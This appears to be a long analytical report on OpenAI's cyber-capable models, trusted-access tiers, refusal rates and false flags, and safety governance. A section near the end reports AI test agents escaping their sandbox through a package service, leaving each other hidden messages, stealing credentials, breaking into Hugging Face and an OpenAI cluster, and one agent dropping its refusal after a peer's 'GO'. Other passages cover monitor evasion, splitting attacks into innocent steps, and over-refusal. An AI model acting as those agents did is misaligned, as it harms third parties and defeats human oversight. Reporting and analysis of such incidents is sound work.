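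C# Corner calls GPT-5.5-Cyber the most powerful of the three, but OpenAI trained the first preview mainly to refuse fewer requests and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. An updated version in June was also more capable. According to CyberMaterial, it reproduced 85.6% of the known vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark, compared with 81.8% for the preview. Only about 30 partners had access to the updated version.

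### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

In August, OpenAI reorganized the program into Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, for advanced research and authorized attacks. OpenAI blocks requests in two ways, by placing filters around the model and by training the model to refuse. OpenAI said that Blue removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's refusals in place. Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

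OpenAI compared the models on an internal set of advanced requests, such as building exploit chains, getting around logins and gaining higher privileges on a computer.

| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on this test, but the test used the kind of requests OpenAI reserves for Red. It doesn't show how much Blue helps with its main purposes, code review and malware analysis. The GPT-5.5-Cyber result is more troubling for the program, because even people OpenAI had vetted for its most permissive model could expect it to refuse more than four in ten such requests. OpenAI acknowledged that researchers had complained of persistent refusals.

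In one published example, the user asks for a program that bypasses the Mac's password store and decrypts a browser's cookies, which can give someone access to accounts without a password. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. In May, OpenAI had listed credential theft among the activities it would continue to block for trusted users. The example doesn't strictly break that rule, because a penetration tester may have a legitimate reason to build such a tool. But a thief could make the same request, so the example shows how much OpenAI had come to depend on vetting the user.

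GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. But for some defensive work, users with Blue access to GPT-5.6 Sol already had the better model. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse on a test that combined finding vulnerabilities with writing them up, which OpenAI attributed to its sometimes shorter, less detailed reports. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access also did better on a harder exploit test with the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit.

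### Access through security companies

On the same day, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced a larger partner program and named 16 companies, including consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG and security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Approved partners could use Blue or Red in the products and services they sell. For example, a bank could hire a partner to attack the bank's systems with GPT-5.6-Cyber, without running the model itself.

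This arrangement lets more organizations get results from the strongest models without direct access to them. The partner can't pass its access on to the customer. The partner and customer agree on what the partner may test, and the partner reviews the findings before anyone acts on them. Depending on the work, OpenAI's safeguards can also include identity checks, logging and monitoring.

A day later, OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced access to both tiers through Amazon's cloud service, though customers still needed OpenAI's approval.

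### The terms in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the limits that researchers set. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* rates it as more dangerous than its predecessor, classifying GPT-6 Cyber as Critical and GPT-5.6-Cyber as High. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first.

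The table shows the rules OpenAI had published by the end of November. "Reduced" means the user gets fewer refusals than with standard safeguards.

| Model | No special access | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard | Standard, unless the user's organization has Red | Reduced |
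| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard | Standard | Reduced |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, with separate approval |

These rules most affect people who work alone. In August, OpenAI said that both tiers were available to approved individuals. By late November, individuals could apply only for Blue, though some might still have had Red as an exception. An independent researcher with Blue therefore had the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as someone who had never applied. OpenAI said in November that it was working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users.

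An individual applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan and verify their identity. They must also turn on stricter account security and register a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. The key also protects other people, because without it someone who stole a trusted user's password would get that user's access to the models. OpenAI first gave existing users until 1 September to add a key, according to an earlier version of its help page, and later moved the deadline to 1 October.

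OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different route for companies. They fill in a form and confirm details about the business with Persona, a verification company. OpenAI then decides which tier they can have. Red customers must use single sign-on, which lets the company control its employees' logins centrally. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list. After approval, an administrator still has to turn on access for chosen people or projects. The access is only for internal security work unless the company is in the partner program.

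When OpenAI decides on an application, it considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". An identity check is fairly objective, but the last criterion requires someone's judgment. Relying on that judgment is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in April that it should not decide centrally who gets to defend themselves.

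### False flags

Complaints began within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release. In *Ask HN*, a February post on Hacker News, a paying user said Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering, even though the user had verified their identity. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another user accused the company of "locking people out" with false alarms, and quoted its promise to notify people when it rerouted them. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* reports that Codex displayed these notices by the end of April, and counts dozens of reports of false alarms.

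The complaints continued into the summer. In the forum post *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a user who had used Codex only for ordinary web pages could not tell from the warning what they had done wrong. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026) describes users who believed that words such as "token", "secrets" or "scan" were setting off the monitor. They had to guess because they saw only the warning, without the reasoning behind it. OpenAI's reasoning monitor should be able to distinguish password management from an attack, but its low precision on borderline examples makes such mistakes plausible.

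None of these reports shows how common false flags are. People who are wrongly flagged are more likely to write about their experience than people who aren't, and outsiders can't check every account of what the user was doing. OpenAI concedes in *Cybersecurity checks* that it may flag legitimate security work while it is still calibrating its API safeguards, but it expects the safeguards to affect only a small portion of traffic. Even that could be a serious problem for defenders, because they send a large share of the requests that look like attacks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from several companies' leading models, not just OpenAI's.

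A mistake can also affect people who didn't send the flagged request. OpenAI may cut off a whole business for suspicious activity if the business uses the API without giving OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users. With identifiers, OpenAI can restrict a single user after human review and warnings. Either restriction ends after seven days, and the business can ask support to restore access sooner.

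### Identity checks

OpenAI's main remedy for false flags is to have users verify their identity, but *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* reports that some wrongly flagged users could not complete verification. After correcting a technical problem in its verification process, OpenAI also removed Blue access from the affected users. It apologized and told them to apply again, but did not guarantee that they would get it back.

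Applicants whom OpenAI rejects have little recourse. OpenAI may let them try again, but its support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. Some of this secrecy has a reason, since a detailed explanation would help an attacker prepare a better application. But without an explanation, an honest applicant can't tell whether to correct a document, buy a different security key or give up. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, however well qualified the applicant.

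The checks make misuse harder. A verified person has more to lose than someone using a throwaway account, and a ban is harder to evade if the user needs a new identity. But verification can't establish whether a real person with a genuine job will stay within the work they described. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that bad actors might gain trusted access, so it continues to monitor people after approving them.

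### Large firms and independent maintainers

O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetted access protects companies that can afford "high-tier compliance contracts", while the open-source projects they depend on have no budget for them. He calls the restrictions a practical response to dual use and welcomes a head start for defenders, but he worries that independent maintainers will be subjected to other people's automated discovery tools.

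OpenAI says that no contract or purchase guarantees access, but its terms favor established organizations. A company with an IT department can easily set up single sign-on and a list of approved addresses. A volunteer who maintains a widely used library may understand its code better than anyone, but has no business or enterprise organization through which to apply for Red.

Individuals can still get Blue, which OpenAI recommends as the starting point for most defenders. OpenAI also invites open-source maintainers and nonprofits to apply for subsidized access, and it expects partners to bring the strongest models to organizations that can't run them. These measures help with the cost and with finding flaws, but a subsidy doesn't make an individual eligible for Red. Maintainers who want GPT-6 Cyber to examine their code generally need an approved organization to do it for them, which will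 have its own priorities.

This may be enough for many maintainers, because a good patch is just as useful if someone else used the model to write it. It works less well for a project that no approved company has a reason to study. O'Shei expects comparable models to become widely available eventually. The head start will help a project only if its maintainers fix the flaws such models can find before then.

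## How release documents placed defense beside capability

OpenAI announced most of its help for defenders in the same months that it reported how good its models had become at hacking, and often in the same documents. Six of these documents, published between October 2025 and February 2026, show how the company came to connect the two, which it had not done at first.

### Aardvark and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

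When OpenAI announced Aardvark on 30 October, it wrote that defenders have to find and patch flaws before their adversaries do, and that it was working to "tip that balance in favor of defenders". It did not mention the Preparedness Framework or the High threshold, although an agent that finds flaws in code and tries to trigger them comes close to one of the framework's two routes to High, the automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. OpenAI presented the skill only as a service to defenders. It said it was running a private beta so that partners could help improve the agent's accuracy and reports, and it expressed no worry about who might use the agent.

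The omission may be innocent. OpenAI applies its framework to agents as well as models, but only to agents that represent "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". Aardvark ran on GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August without treating it as High in cybersecurity. Still, someone who read only the Aardvark announcement would not have learned that OpenAI was tracking the same skill as a possible source of severe harm.

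OpenAI connected defense to capability 19 days later, in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It judged the model to be below its High threshold for cyber capability but expected later models to cross it "in the near future". None of the Safety Advisory Group recommendations it listed mentioned defenders. But OpenAI warned that "technical mitigations alone may not be sufficient to prevent harm", because attack and defense often look very similar, so it said it was also trying to "strengthen the ecosystem and accelerate defenders". It named Aardvark as an early example.

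If a filter can't reliably tell an attacker's request from a defender's, it will either let some attacks through or block a lot of legitimate work. Fixing flaws in widely used software reduces the damage from the attacks that get through. It also protects against attackers who use another company's model, which OpenAI's filters can't do. But the argument holds only if Aardvark fixes a meaningful share of the flaws that attackers could otherwise use. OpenAI wrote that it was using Aardvark to improve open-source security "at global scale". Less than three weeks earlier, it had reported ten CVEs and a private beta.

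OpenAI published its launch post, *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), a day after the card. It wrote that the model was its most capable cybersecurity model so far and that cyber capabilities were "rapidly evolving". It was therefore preparing for High capability, improving its safeguards and working to let defenders benefit from the improved cyber capabilities "through programs like Aardvark". The card had presented Aardvark as a partial remedy for the limits of safeguards, while the post presented it as a way for defenders to share in the new model's abilities. OpenAI didn't say whether Aardvark would switch from GPT-5 to the new model.

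### The December warning and GPT-5.2-Codex

OpenAI began its December post with the rise in capture-the-flag scores and said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. It then described its safeguards, followed by its programs for defenders. It linked the warning to the programs by saying that it was investing in defensive uses "as these capabilities advance". It wanted to give "significant advantages" to defenders, whom it called "often outnumbered and under-resourced".

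Many of the programs did not exist yet. OpenAI said it would "soon" introduce trusted access, would establish a Frontier Risk Council and planned to explore grants. Aardvark already existed, but OpenAI had announced its plan to offer free scans to selected open-source projects in October. OpenAI was also working on shared descriptions of cyber threats through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit backed by leading AI companies. According to Axios, OpenAI helped start the forum in 2023.

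Journalists could use the post for a story about either risk or defense. OpenAI shared it first with Axios, whose headline was about the risk from new models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* led with the defensive work, but also quoted Jon Abbott, chief executive of the security company ThreatAware, who took the post as a reason to get basic protections right. He said that such models had "dramatically lowered" the barrier to entry for criminals. His claim went further than the post, which described what upcoming models might be able to do.

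Eight days later, OpenAI released a model with what it called "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities". The subtitle of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) presents it as a model for "professional software engineering and defensive cybersecurity". "Defensive" describes the intended customers, since attackers could use any of the model's defensive skills too. To show the improvement, OpenAI included a chart of capture-the-flag scores, which measure how well a model breaks into systems. OpenAI's main example of defensive work was an engineer who found flaws in React with the help of the previous model.

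The text below the subtitle is more balanced. OpenAI wrote that the advances could strengthen security but also "raise new dual-use risks", and that the model was still below High. It was also piloting trusted access by invitation, and it believed this approach would "balance accessibility with safety". It ended by saying it hoped that releasing the model "gradually" would "maximize defensive impact while reducing the risk of misuse". The release was gradual only in some respects. Every paying ChatGPT user could use GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex that day, while developers waited some weeks for API access, and only invited users would get the more permissive models.

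### Defense inside the safeguards of GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, when OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, it included help for defenders among the safeguards. The GPT-5.3-Codex card groups cyber safeguards under two headings, "Impede and disrupt threat actors" and "Support and enable defenders". The second covers Trusted Access for Cyber, free use of Aardvark for selected open-source projects, work with the Frontier Model Forum, and partnerships with outside groups to develop cyber evaluations. Of these, only Trusted Access and Aardvark give defenders something to work with. Better evaluations help everyone judge how dangerous a model is without fixing any vulnerabilities.

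OpenAI wrote that the "primary focus" of the safeguards at launch was to impede attackers, and it called support for defenders "nascent". It expected powerful cyber capabilities to spread quickly, which would make limiting access to its own models less effective. It therefore thought helping defenders would be "centrally important" in the medium term.

The card's evidence is just as lopsided. On impeding attackers, OpenAI published the monitor's error rates and the results of two campaigns in which testers spent 3,526 hours trying to defeat it. The testers found six methods that worked on all six forbidden requests they were given, and 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. The card has no comparable figures on supporting defenders. OpenAI did not report how many projects Aardvark had scanned under the free offer or how many flaws their maintainers had fixed.

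OpenAI mentioned one result in favor of defense, which was that US government experts had found new bugs with the model. It wrote that this "helps to validate the approach of empowering defenders". The result shows that the model can help skilled people fix software, but also that it could help skilled attackers. Whether defenders or attackers gain more depends on who has access to the model and how quickly the bugs are patched.

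### Benefit, access and safeguard

Across these documents, OpenAI used defense to support three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Where OpenAI made it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is good for security | The subtitle and React example in the GPT-5.2-Codex announcement | Defenders do better with the model than without it, and attackers don't gain as much |
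| Some users should have more access | The trusted access pilot, later Trusted Access for Cyber | These users have legitimate work that the ordinary safeguards block, and they rarely misuse the extra access |
| Support for defenders makes a release safer | The safeguards section of the GPT-5.3-Codex card | Severe harm becomes less likely because of the support |

When a security engineer finds a serious flaw using the model through an ordinary subscription, the discovery is evidence that the model can benefit defenders. It doesn't show that anyone needs special access, since the engineer managed without it, or that releasing the model made severe attacks less likely overall.

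Trusted Access is hard to classify because OpenAI used it to support all three claims. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI said it was launching the program because its monitor would probably flag some "important and valuable uses" of the model, which is an argument for giving some users more access. It also called the program an identity-based gate that would reduce the risk from malicious users, which makes it a safeguard, and said the program would help make software in general harder to attack, which is a benefit.

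Trusted Access can reduce the risk of misuse only by denying extra access to people who haven't passed the checks. It could therefore limit misuse even if no approved user ever fixed a flaw. But even if OpenAI vetted everyone perfectly, the program could fail to help defenders, because approved users might have too little time to patch what they find.

Aardvark fits the framework's idea of a safeguard less well. The framework's examples of safeguards against malicious users are refusals, monitoring and trust-based access. OpenAI says these examples are not exhaustive, but none of them involves securing other people's software. Work like Aardvark's comes under the separate guideline to contribute to cyberdefense once a model reaches High. On this reading, OpenAI ought to do such work because its models have become dangerous, and the work isn't evidence that a particular release is safe.

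Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to choose a way to measure how well each safeguard works and a level it has to reach. This would apply to Aardvark if OpenAI counted it as a safeguard, but the company published no such measure or level for its support for defenders. One could be in the internal report that the GPT-5.3-Codex card summarizes, which OpenAI partly withheld for security reasons. But a target for the number of open-source flaws fixed would hardly help an attacker, so security would be a poor reason to keep it secret.

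### Whether benefits counted in the decision to release

In the six documents, OpenAI never justifies releasing a model by weighing its expected benefits against its risks. The framework didn't require a decision about cyber safeguards for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max or GPT-5.2-Codex, because OpenAI had judged both models to be below High. The passages on defense in those two models' documents therefore had no formal role in their approval.

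GPT-5.3-Codex did need such a decision. According to the card, the internal report on safeguards informed the Safety Advisory Group's finding that they "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". OpenAI's discussion of the remaining risk described ways the safeguards could fail, for example if attackers split a campaign into innocent-looking steps. OpenAI did not argue that the good done by defenders would offset any of that risk.

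That follows the rules OpenAI had set itself. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group bases its finding on the model's capability, the severe harm it could cause, the safeguards and their effectiveness, and the risk other companies' models already pose. Benefits are not among the factors. The framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, but this compares one risk with another. OpenAI must also find that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor.

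The framework's introduction mentions benefits, saying that OpenAI wants to "safely unlock the beneficial uses" of its models. These benefits are the reason for having a release process, but OpenAI doesn't count them when deciding whether a model passes. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 likewise bases the decision to accept a risk on how likely and how large the harm is and whether the safeguards are sufficient, without considering how useful the model might be.

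Leaving benefits out makes sense because a company can easily claim large benefits for a product it wants to sell. If those claims could offset a risk of mass harm, the company might persuade itself to release almost anything. But a rule based only on risk leaves out the harm caused by excessive caution. If a safeguard stops a hospital's security team from testing a patch, the framework doesn't require anyone to count that as a harm.

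In practice, OpenAI considered benefits when deciding how strict to make its safeguards. In December, it wrote that no system could guarantee complete prevention of cyber misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses", which meant accepting some misuse so that defenders could keep working. In a smaller example, the GPT-5.3-Codex card reported that the model followed OpenAI's cyber policy slightly less well than GPT-5.2 Thinking but was more helpful with legitimate security work. With the monitor, OpenAI made the opposite choice and accepted that false alarms would sometimes block low-risk work.

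These choices involve a trade-off that the phrase "maximize defensive impact while reducing the risk of misuse" conceals. Suppose OpenAI loosens a filter, and defenders fix 100 more flaws while attackers succeed in one more intrusion. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious the flaws and the intrusion are, and on how much weight OpenAI gives each. OpenAI has to make a judgment like this whenever it adjusts a filter, but it hasn't published one.

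Benefits could also affect the final decision to release a model. The framework doesn't define how small a risk must be before safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that it therefore "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains, so an executive who expected large benefits might settle for weaker safeguards. The company promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, and the reasoning it published for GPT-5.3-Codex was about safeguards.

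### Who could use the models and the defensive tools

OpenAI gave its general coding models to many more people than its special tools for defenders.

| Date | New Codex model | Tools and access for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the default in Codex on ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business, Edu and Enterprise plans | Aardvark in private beta, by application |
| 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex, for all paying ChatGPT users in Codex | Aardvark still in private beta; trusted access pilot by invitation |
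| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, with its cyber capabilities available to logged-in users by default, under monitoring | Aardvark free for selected open-source projects; Trusted Access open to individuals who verify their identity |

The difference in access was greatest in November. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max replaced the previous default on the day of the launch post, so subscribers got the company's strongest cyber model without asking for it. A team that wanted Aardvark had to apply, and OpenAI chose among the applicants. OpenAI did not open Aardvark more widely until 6 March 2026, 15 weeks after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max launched, and it released two more Codex models in the meantime.

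Many Codex subscribers are defenders. A programmer can ask the ordinary model to look for flaws in a project, and the general release probably reached far more people who maintain software than the Aardvark beta did. But attackers could subscribe on the same terms. To gain an advantage, defenders need something that attackers don't have, such as earlier access, a better tool or free use of the models, and OpenAI offered these to only a few.

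OpenAI also had sensible reasons to expand Aardvark slowly. A scanner that sends many false reports wastes the time of the maintainers it is supposed to help, and OpenAI was still working on accuracy during the beta. The slow expansion therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI was insincere about helping defenders, but it does mean that Aardvark could have offset only a small part of any additional risk from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max when that model came out.

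### The Frontier Risk Council

The Frontier Risk Council was supposed to bring people from outside OpenAI into these decisions. In December 2025, OpenAI described it as an advisory group of experienced defenders and security practitioners that would start with cybersecurity and later cover other dangerous capabilities. Members would advise on the boundary between useful capability and potential misuse. OpenAI said that what it learned from them would "directly inform our evaluations and safeguards", and promised to share more about the council "soon".

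Axios and Infosecurity Magazine both reported the promise, and *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025), a five-point brief for Bloomberg, devoted two points to the council. A year later, there seems to be no public record of the council's members, its meetings or any advice it gave.

OpenAI left the council out of two documents where it would have been natural to mention it. The February card refers readers to the December post and lists several of its initiatives, but not the council. The May *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on input from outside experts, which covers independent evaluators, tests of OpenAI's safeguards and expert opinions for the Safety Advisory Group, but does not name the council.

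OpenAI has been more open about another advisory body. Its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* described the members' careers, reported that they had met in person the week before, and explained how individual members had influenced the company's parental controls. In November 2026, OpenAI also appointed Dan Driscoll, a former US Secretary of the Army, to advise on how AI can strengthen national and cyber security, but it did not present his job as part of the Frontier Risk Council. One adviser who works mainly with governments and allies would also be a poor substitute for a group of working defenders.

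The council may be working in private, or OpenAI may have dropped the idea or given its task to someone else. Less than two months after promising the council, OpenAI published its categories of low-risk and high-risk dual use, which set the boundary the council's members were supposed to advise on. The company acknowledged that experts might disagree about borderline cases. Cybersecurity experts labeled the examples it used to test its monitor, but OpenAI did not say whether outside defenders had helped decide where to set the boundary.

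### Reassurance or disclosure

A critic could read the passages on defense as reassurance meant to make the bad news beside them easier to accept. The GPT-5.2-Codex announcement is the strongest evidence for this reading. Its subtitle presents a large gain in hacking ability as a product feature for defenders, and its conclusion calls the release gradual even though every paying user already had the model. The claim that Aardvark was improving open-source security "at global scale" also supports this reading, as do the programs in the December post that OpenAI had not yet started. A council or grant program is easy to announce, and readers may remember the announcement as an accomplishment.

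On a more charitable reading, OpenAI was disclosing a problem and explaining how it planned to respond. In November, it reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not reached High, but it also chose to predict that its models soon would. In December, it gave a news outlet early access to a warning about its own future products. Axios pointed out that OpenAI had done much the same with biological weapons, warning in June 2025 about a risk for which its ChatGPT Agent was rated "high" in July. OpenAI's system cards also included information it would have left out if it had only wanted to reassure readers. The company admitted that technical protections might not be enough and that its support for defenders was at an early stage. It also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had needed only about ten hours to build an attack that could get past OpenAI's monitor.

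Even in December, OpenAI described the risk differently in different places. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the models' ability to work for long periods was the "forcing function" behind the warning. He added that defenders would catch this kind of brute-force attack "pretty easily" in any defended environment. That reassures only organizations that have such defenses, and OpenAI's post described defenders as short of people and resources.

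The charitable reading fits the two system cards and most of the December post, while the critical one fits the GPT-5.2-Codex announcement. This is partly because companies write system cards to report on risks and launch posts to attract customers. But far more people probably read launch posts, and someone who read only the subtitle of the December launch post would not have learned that OpenAI was preparing for a dangerous threshold.

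The documents don't establish OpenAI's motives, but they contain promises that outsiders can check. Within three months of the December post, OpenAI had opened trusted access to individuals, committed $10 million in credits to its grant program and begun giving open-source maintainers free use of Aardvark. That is more than one would expect if the programs were meant only to soften the news about capability. The exception is the Frontier Risk Council, the promise that would have given outside defenders a regular part in deciding what OpenAI's models should refuse to do.

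## The August 2026 finding on Astra and the expansion of Daybreak

When OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability in February 2026, most of its evidence came from puzzles and simulated networks. By August, when it had to decide whether Astra had reached the Critical level, other OpenAI models had already broken into a real company's systems.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company did not intend to release and that was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

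The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must turn a known flaw into a working exploit and retrieve a hidden string. Each agent worked in a sandbox, without internet access or contact with the others. But the agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service inside OpenAI's network that could reach the internet. They found flaws that let them send their own requests out through it. They also left notes for each other in Artifactory, at first in files and later in directory names.

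Some agents that were stuck on their tasks began searching other companies' systems for answers. On 10 July, one found Hugging Face passwords and keys that users had accidentally exposed on the public web, and shared them. Over the next two days, agents used these and previously unknown flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and collect more credentials. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one exploit and copied some private test data into a public dataset. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

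Most of the agents had already derived the string they needed from the benchmark's public code. They kept going because the published version of the test also checks whether an agent used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version didn't, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. Some agents refused to join in. One wrote that it should not harm real systems, but carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

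Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI. The company had spotted the intrusion with the help of AI and then used AI agents to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers. Hugging Face did not name the companies whose safeguards had blocked its requests, and said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. Still, this is the most serious false alarm on record in OpenAI's story, because full safeguards stopped the victim from using commercial models to investigate an attack carried out by models with reduced safeguards.

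### Demands for details

OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Three days later, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that the company had promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers but had given no date. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defenses, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Marcus Hutchins, a security expert and hacker, called the disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

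OpenAI published the technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published an independent investigation of the models' behavior the same day. OpenAI's account partly answers Hutchins, because it includes facts that a publicity department would have left out. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with an Artifactory outage in early July didn't realize what the agents were doing. They rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and within days the agents had a new board.

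OpenAI also admitted that the monitors it used for much of its other internal work were not running on these tests. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. The incident shows why the internal safeguards at issue in the Midas Project's complaint are important even when no customer is using the model.

### What the incident implies for the earlier tests

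On 17 August, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the incident showed the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models. In *The Defender's Window*, he points out that the agents got into two companies' systems on their own by combining unknown flaws with leaked credentials. He doesn't say which of OpenAI's estimates were wrong, but the August account suggests several reasons why the company's tests could have produced estimates that were too low.

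One difference is that OpenAI's tests measured what a model could do in separate attempts, while these agents pooled their discoveries. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making any given one. A single agent would have a one-in-a-million chance of making all three, and a thousand agents working separately would have about a 0.1% chance that at least one succeeded. If the thousand shared everything they found, they would almost certainly have all three. Real discoveries aren't independent like this, and the agents often got in each other's way. But a test that keeps agents apart can badly underestimate what they could do together.

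The scoring was also a problem because an agent could help break into another company while the benchmark recorded only a failure. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The amount of computing mattered too, since the agents that drove the incident had used far more than usual on their tasks.

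OpenAI had also been too optimistic about defenders. Fouad Matin had said in December that they would catch brute-force attacks "pretty easily". Hugging Face caught this one within days, but only after the agents had moved through several of its clusters. OpenAI's decisive alert came on 19 July, more than two months after an agent left the first note in Artifactory.

This evidence makes a low score much less reassuring, especially if the model worked alone, with limited effort, on a pass-or-fail task. It doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to clear GPT-5.1-Codex-Max or GPT-5.2-Codex, which were older and weaker models.

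OpenAI says its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. For example, the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This is good news for customers, but the Preparedness Framework classifies models by what they can do, not what they tend to do. To measure capability, OpenAI has to test models that hardly ever refuse, which leaves only the sandbox and the monitoring to keep them from reaching the internet.

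Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that some AI safety experts thought the incident had shown Critical capability. Their view was reasonable, because Critical covers models that can attack a hardened target in a new way when given only a general goal, and these agents had not been given the goal of attacking Hugging Face. Whether Hugging Face was a hardened target is less clear, since the agents got in with the help of leaked credentials. On 7 August, OpenAI repeated that GPT-5.6 Sol was High. Its 26 August post did not assign the research model a level. If that model was Critical, the framework required safeguards during its development that OpenAI did not have in place.

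### The finding of 7 August

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had used the same reasoning for GPT-5.3-Codex in February, but had published that finding together with the model. OpenAI announced the Astra finding the day after reaching it, almost four weeks before the model's release.

OpenAI gave almost no evidence for the finding. It cited internal evaluations from "the past few days" and expert assessments, but gave no scores or examples. It also said that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders couldn't check the finding, but OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate it, since the finding obliged the company to slow its own work.

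OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and better protection of the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. Automated monitors would read Astra's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, and security staff could interrupt it. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and safety organizations test the model.

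After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had separately paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. These delays and added computing costs were larger than any OpenAI had reported when it first treated a model as High.

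OpenAI mentioned defenders in one sentence of its 7 August announcement, writing that models with advanced cyber skills should help them find and fix flaws before attackers do. It announced no program, money or date for giving defenders Astra.

### How Daybreak fits together

Three days later, OpenAI expanded Daybreak and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber in a separate post that didn't mention Astra by name. The model it offered to defenders was therefore different from the one it was worried about.

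OpenAI had launched Daybreak in May as a competitor to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* called it a more open but still "carefully gated" alternative. In June, OpenAI shifted the emphasis from finding flaws to producing patches, and said that its models had already generated some for browsers and operating systems. By the autumn, Daybreak had these main parts:

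| Part | What it provides |
|---|---|
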